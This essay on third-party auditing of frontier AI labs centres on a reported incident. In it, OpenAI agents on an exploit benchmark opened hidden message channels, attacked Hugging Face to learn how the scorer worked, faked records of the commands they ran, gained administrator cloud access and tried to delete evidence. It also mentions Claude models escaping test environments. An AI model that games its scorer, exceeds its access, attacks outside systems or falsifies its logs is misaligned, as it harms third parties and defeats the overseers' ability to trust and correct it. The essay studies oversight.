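In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, the exploit-building test that Z.ai later used for GLM-5.3. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

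### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risk. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid what they did. OpenAI added the question of whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour.

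The investigators had planned one two-day visit but made three, totalling six days, because they pointed out gaps in the data in their draft reports and OpenAI invited them back to fill them. At first they had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could make attackers look more typical than they were. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. A single review of the first transcripts would have rested on much weaker evidence.

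| Evidence | What the investigators had | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | More than 70,000 messages and files from the main board | Agents also used other channels |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, with the agents' raw reasoning | Most lacked a small part of the agent's activity |
| Staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers | Questions about safeguards and repairs were out of scope |
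| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version with fewer safeguards | No access to the internal model behind most of the attack |
| OpenAI's systems | Copies of data on request | No direct access |

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could state whether the removals affected its conclusions, and it wrote that nothing important was missing except where noted. OpenAI also allowed at most 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators' private report had more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others. The company suggested corrections and changes to emphasis and tone. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits to analyse the data.

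METR usually has less access than it had in the OpenAI inquiry. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested the model through an API over 10 business days, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. METR had access closer to that of the OpenAI inquiry for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning.

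### What the outsiders found

OpenAI and the outside investigators published separate reports on 26 August, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). METR's report changed the public understanding of the attack's size. People had previously believed that only one or two agents were responsible, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

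METR also explained why the agents attacked Hugging Face, which readers could not judge from OpenAI's report because it quoted almost none of the agents' reasoning. They attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They did not need to steal the answers, because within hours they had worked out a general way to produce them. But many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject an answer obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to evade.

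The agents also tried to falsify their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, they made it look as if a different command had run. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, added that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This matters for designing safeguards, because a developer that sees only the falsified records might conclude that the agents were mainly hiding from their human overseers.

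The two reports do not fully confirm each other. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment informed its analysis. METR did not see that report before publication and was not asked to verify it.

### What they could not check

OpenAI's report covered much that METR's did not. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported OpenAI's findings that its agents had gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and that there had been earlier warnings. METR's agreement excluded the extent of the breach, the failure of the safeguards and the planned repairs. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate key findings, but the public has no independent report on these questions comparable to METR's.

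The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI had disclosed that agents used unauthorised message boards during training from May, but METR's investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Outsiders therefore know a good deal about what the agents did during one week, but must rely on OpenAI to explain why they were inclined to do it.

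The agents or someone else might also have altered the evidence before METR saw it. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to a system that stored it. METR saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed. It thought significant tampering was unlikely but could not rule it out.

To find out how complete the transcripts were, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. It estimated that it had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. For a share of 90%, the standard error of such a sample is:

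√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

The true share was therefore probably between 84% and 96%. This range is precise enough for most of METR's conclusions, but it covers only the main board. METR relied partly on OpenAI's estimate of how much of the agents' communication took place on that board.

The largest practical problem was the amount of text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens each, or about 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 130,000 hours, or 65 working years, to read them all.

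METR therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made some serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an attacking agent's deceptive code submission without making clear that it was malicious. METR did not catch any of its own agents lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. The broad findings are fairly secure because they rest on many messages and METR checked some of them by hand. The selection and interpretation of individual episodes are less reliable.

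### Employee-level access

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow development and to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

Anthropic's first choice of auditor was Accenture, a consulting firm, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay for this work directly and was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Evaluators argued in an open letter that auditors should have no other significant business with the company under review. That seems to exclude Accenture, which already had a joint business group with Anthropic.

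In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open during them.

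METR is the only evaluator so far in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio, which worked on OpenAI's biology tests for gpt-oss, is in the lowest tier; it is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval.

OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

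| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the developer's intentions, and whether existing safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | Models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers debug and align them |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's tests of alignment after training |

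These are well-chosen subjects, and METR can now study training, which its July agreement excluded. But the access looks narrower than Altman promised. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors really seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. It also reports that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. In the same article, OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

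Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's September commitment. He noted that OpenAI linked the pilot to a later agreement at the White House and did not mention the commitment.

### What obliges a company to admit auditors

Six companies accepted external auditing in the White House accord of 29 September, which is voluntary and has no legal force. The European Union's Code of Practice is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code.

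| Arrangement | Who is examined | By whom | Access | What becomes public | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | "Adequate" access, information and time | A summary of the company's risk report, where necessary | August 2025; fines possible a year later |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | External auditors | Largely up to the company | Largely up to the company | Signed September 2026 |
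| Anthropic's highest tier | Anthropic | METR | Similar to its risk assessment staff | METR's findings, with limited redactions | October 2026 |
| OpenAI's pilot | OpenAI | Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | Set separately for each study | Reports from the assessors | November 2026 |

The EU Code exempts a company from using outside evaluators if its model is at least about as safe as one already assessed, or if the company looked early and could not find anyone qualified. A shortage of auditors therefore weakens the requirement to use them, as well as the audits themselves.

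State bills also address the subject, including SB 315 in Illinois and AB 1405 in California. The California bill centres on a public register of AI auditors, which would make it easier to find auditors and to complain about bad ones but would not by itself give them access to laboratories.

### Four levels of assurance

An "audit" can be anything from a week with selected files to permanent surveillance. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on auditing methods, helped develop a scale in *Frontier AI Auditing* to distinguish them, running from AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) to AAL-4. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of the company's information on trust. At the middle levels, they get more time and access and rely less on the company's word. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and should work even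 if the company is trying to deceive them.

The OpenAI inquiry fits best at the first level. The raw reasoning and staff conversations gave METR unusually rich evidence, but OpenAI chose the dates, extracted the data and assured METR that the transcripts were unredacted. METR saw no sign that this assurance was false, but a company determined to hide something could have withheld files that METR did not know to request. METR's team at Anthropic could reach a higher level because it can look through internal systems itself. It would still fall short of the top level because its access excludes model architecture, and auditors at that level should not have to accept the company's account of what the model is.

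### Dependence on the company

A company that invites auditors can later stop inviting them. METR acknowledged in its OpenAI report that it needs good relationships with companies and does not want to discourage them from admitting investigators after future incidents. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stood by its substantive conclusions.

Refusing payment removes one source of pressure on an auditor. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no compensation from AI companies for its evaluations. But METR still needs access, which only the company being evaluated can provide. Accenture needs that access too, and it also has a commercial relationship to protect.

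Publication rights help more. An auditor who can publish without approval and point out each redaction can embarrass a company that hides too much. Private conversations with staff would also help, because employees may know about records that the auditor has not requested. METR has asked developers for both. Neither fully replaces a legal power to demand evidence. California gained a possible route to such evidence when it sued OpenAI in November over this and other incidents, because a court can order a company to hand over documents. But lawsuits are slow and meant to establish liability, so they are a poor way to learn quickly why a model misbehaved.

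### Too few auditors

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects a team that size to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Krell's firm sells security services, but METR's trouble reading 1,300 transcripts supports his objection.

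The shortage also shows in how much of this work METR does. In the second half of 2026 it investigated OpenAI's incident, assessed Anthropic's research, placed six people at Anthropic and agreed to run two assessments at OpenAI. It is also looking into incidents in which Claude models escaped from test environments. If METR tends to overlook a certain kind of problem, its audits of both companies may miss it.

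Auditors can partly compensate by asking narrow questions, as OpenAI's four assessors will. A small team can answer one question about monitoring well, but its report shouldn't be treated as approval of the whole company. The long-term solution is to train more auditors. At a 2024 workshop described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, called for this and for legal protection for outside evaluators. Two years later, companies seem to be admitting auditors faster than new ones are entering the field.

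### More people with access to secrets

Every auditor is another person who could leak or steal something, or whose account an intruder could take over. This risk is small for the weights. The investigators at OpenAI worked on its premises with extracts of data, and six people with company computers add little to the number of employees who already have access.

Commercial secrets are a more serious concern, because METR works inside two direct competitors, and an auditor can carry an idea from one to the other without copying a file. OpenAI's rules for its pilot cover a secure on-site environment, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and Anthropic keeps its model architecture off limits. These precautions are reasonable, but hiding the architecture makes it harder to examine how a model works internally, and companies will often have to choose between protecting their secrets and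 getting a more informative audit.

### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much the public may have to take on trust. Anthropic invited METR to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers, studied internal data for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. The assessment began before the embedded scheme and was separate from it.

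METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In its main analysis of benchmark scores, the ratio was:

recent rate of improvement ÷ earlier rate ≈ 1.9

The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and a version that included other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI, though it was very unsure.

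An outside scientist cannot find out why METR preferred a figure near two, given that range, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

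Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The safety argument for secrecy is stronger here than it was for GPT-4's training data, because knowing how to speed up AI research could bring forward the dangers the audit was meant to measure. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell how many were necessary for safety.

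METR gave the public information that was missing from Anthropic's own publications. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but readers who saw only the public version could not tell how much uncertainty it left out.

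The best remedy short of publication is a second auditor. If Anthropic gave another group the same data and that group reached its own estimate before seeing METR's, agreement between the two would be much stronger evidence than METR's estimate alone. The data would stay secret, but using two auditors for one review would worsen the shortage of auditors.

### Audits and open weights as scientific tools

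For some questions, an audit is more useful than downloading the weights, because weights contain no staff emails, incident logs or unpublished test results. Nobody could have used a model's weights to work out how 1,200 agents running on it at OpenAI had cooperated. An audit is also the only way to compare a company's public statements with its internal ones.

| Scientific use | What an audit can offer |
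|---|---|
| Checking a developer's claim about a closed model | A good substitute, if the auditor sees the evidence behind it |
| Studying a model's internal computations | A substitute only if the company grants white-box access |
| Tracing behaviour to training | Sometimes better than weights alone, because auditors may see the data |
| Repeating another team's experiment | Possible only for another admitted auditor |
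| Testing an idea the company did not approve | Little, unless the agreement leaves the auditor free to explore |
| Building and sharing a modified model | Nothing |

Audits are weakest where science depends on researchers who have no agreement with the developer. Devbunova could not have challenged an auditor's finding about a closed model as freely as she challenged the test-awareness probes. The study that found the direction that controls refusals compared models from several developers, which would have required a separate agreement with each one if the models had been closed.

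Auditors can also lose access to the model they are auditing. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model that had led it, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had helped break into another company, but it meant that METR could read what the agents had written and could not rerun the model under different conditions to see what would have stopped them.
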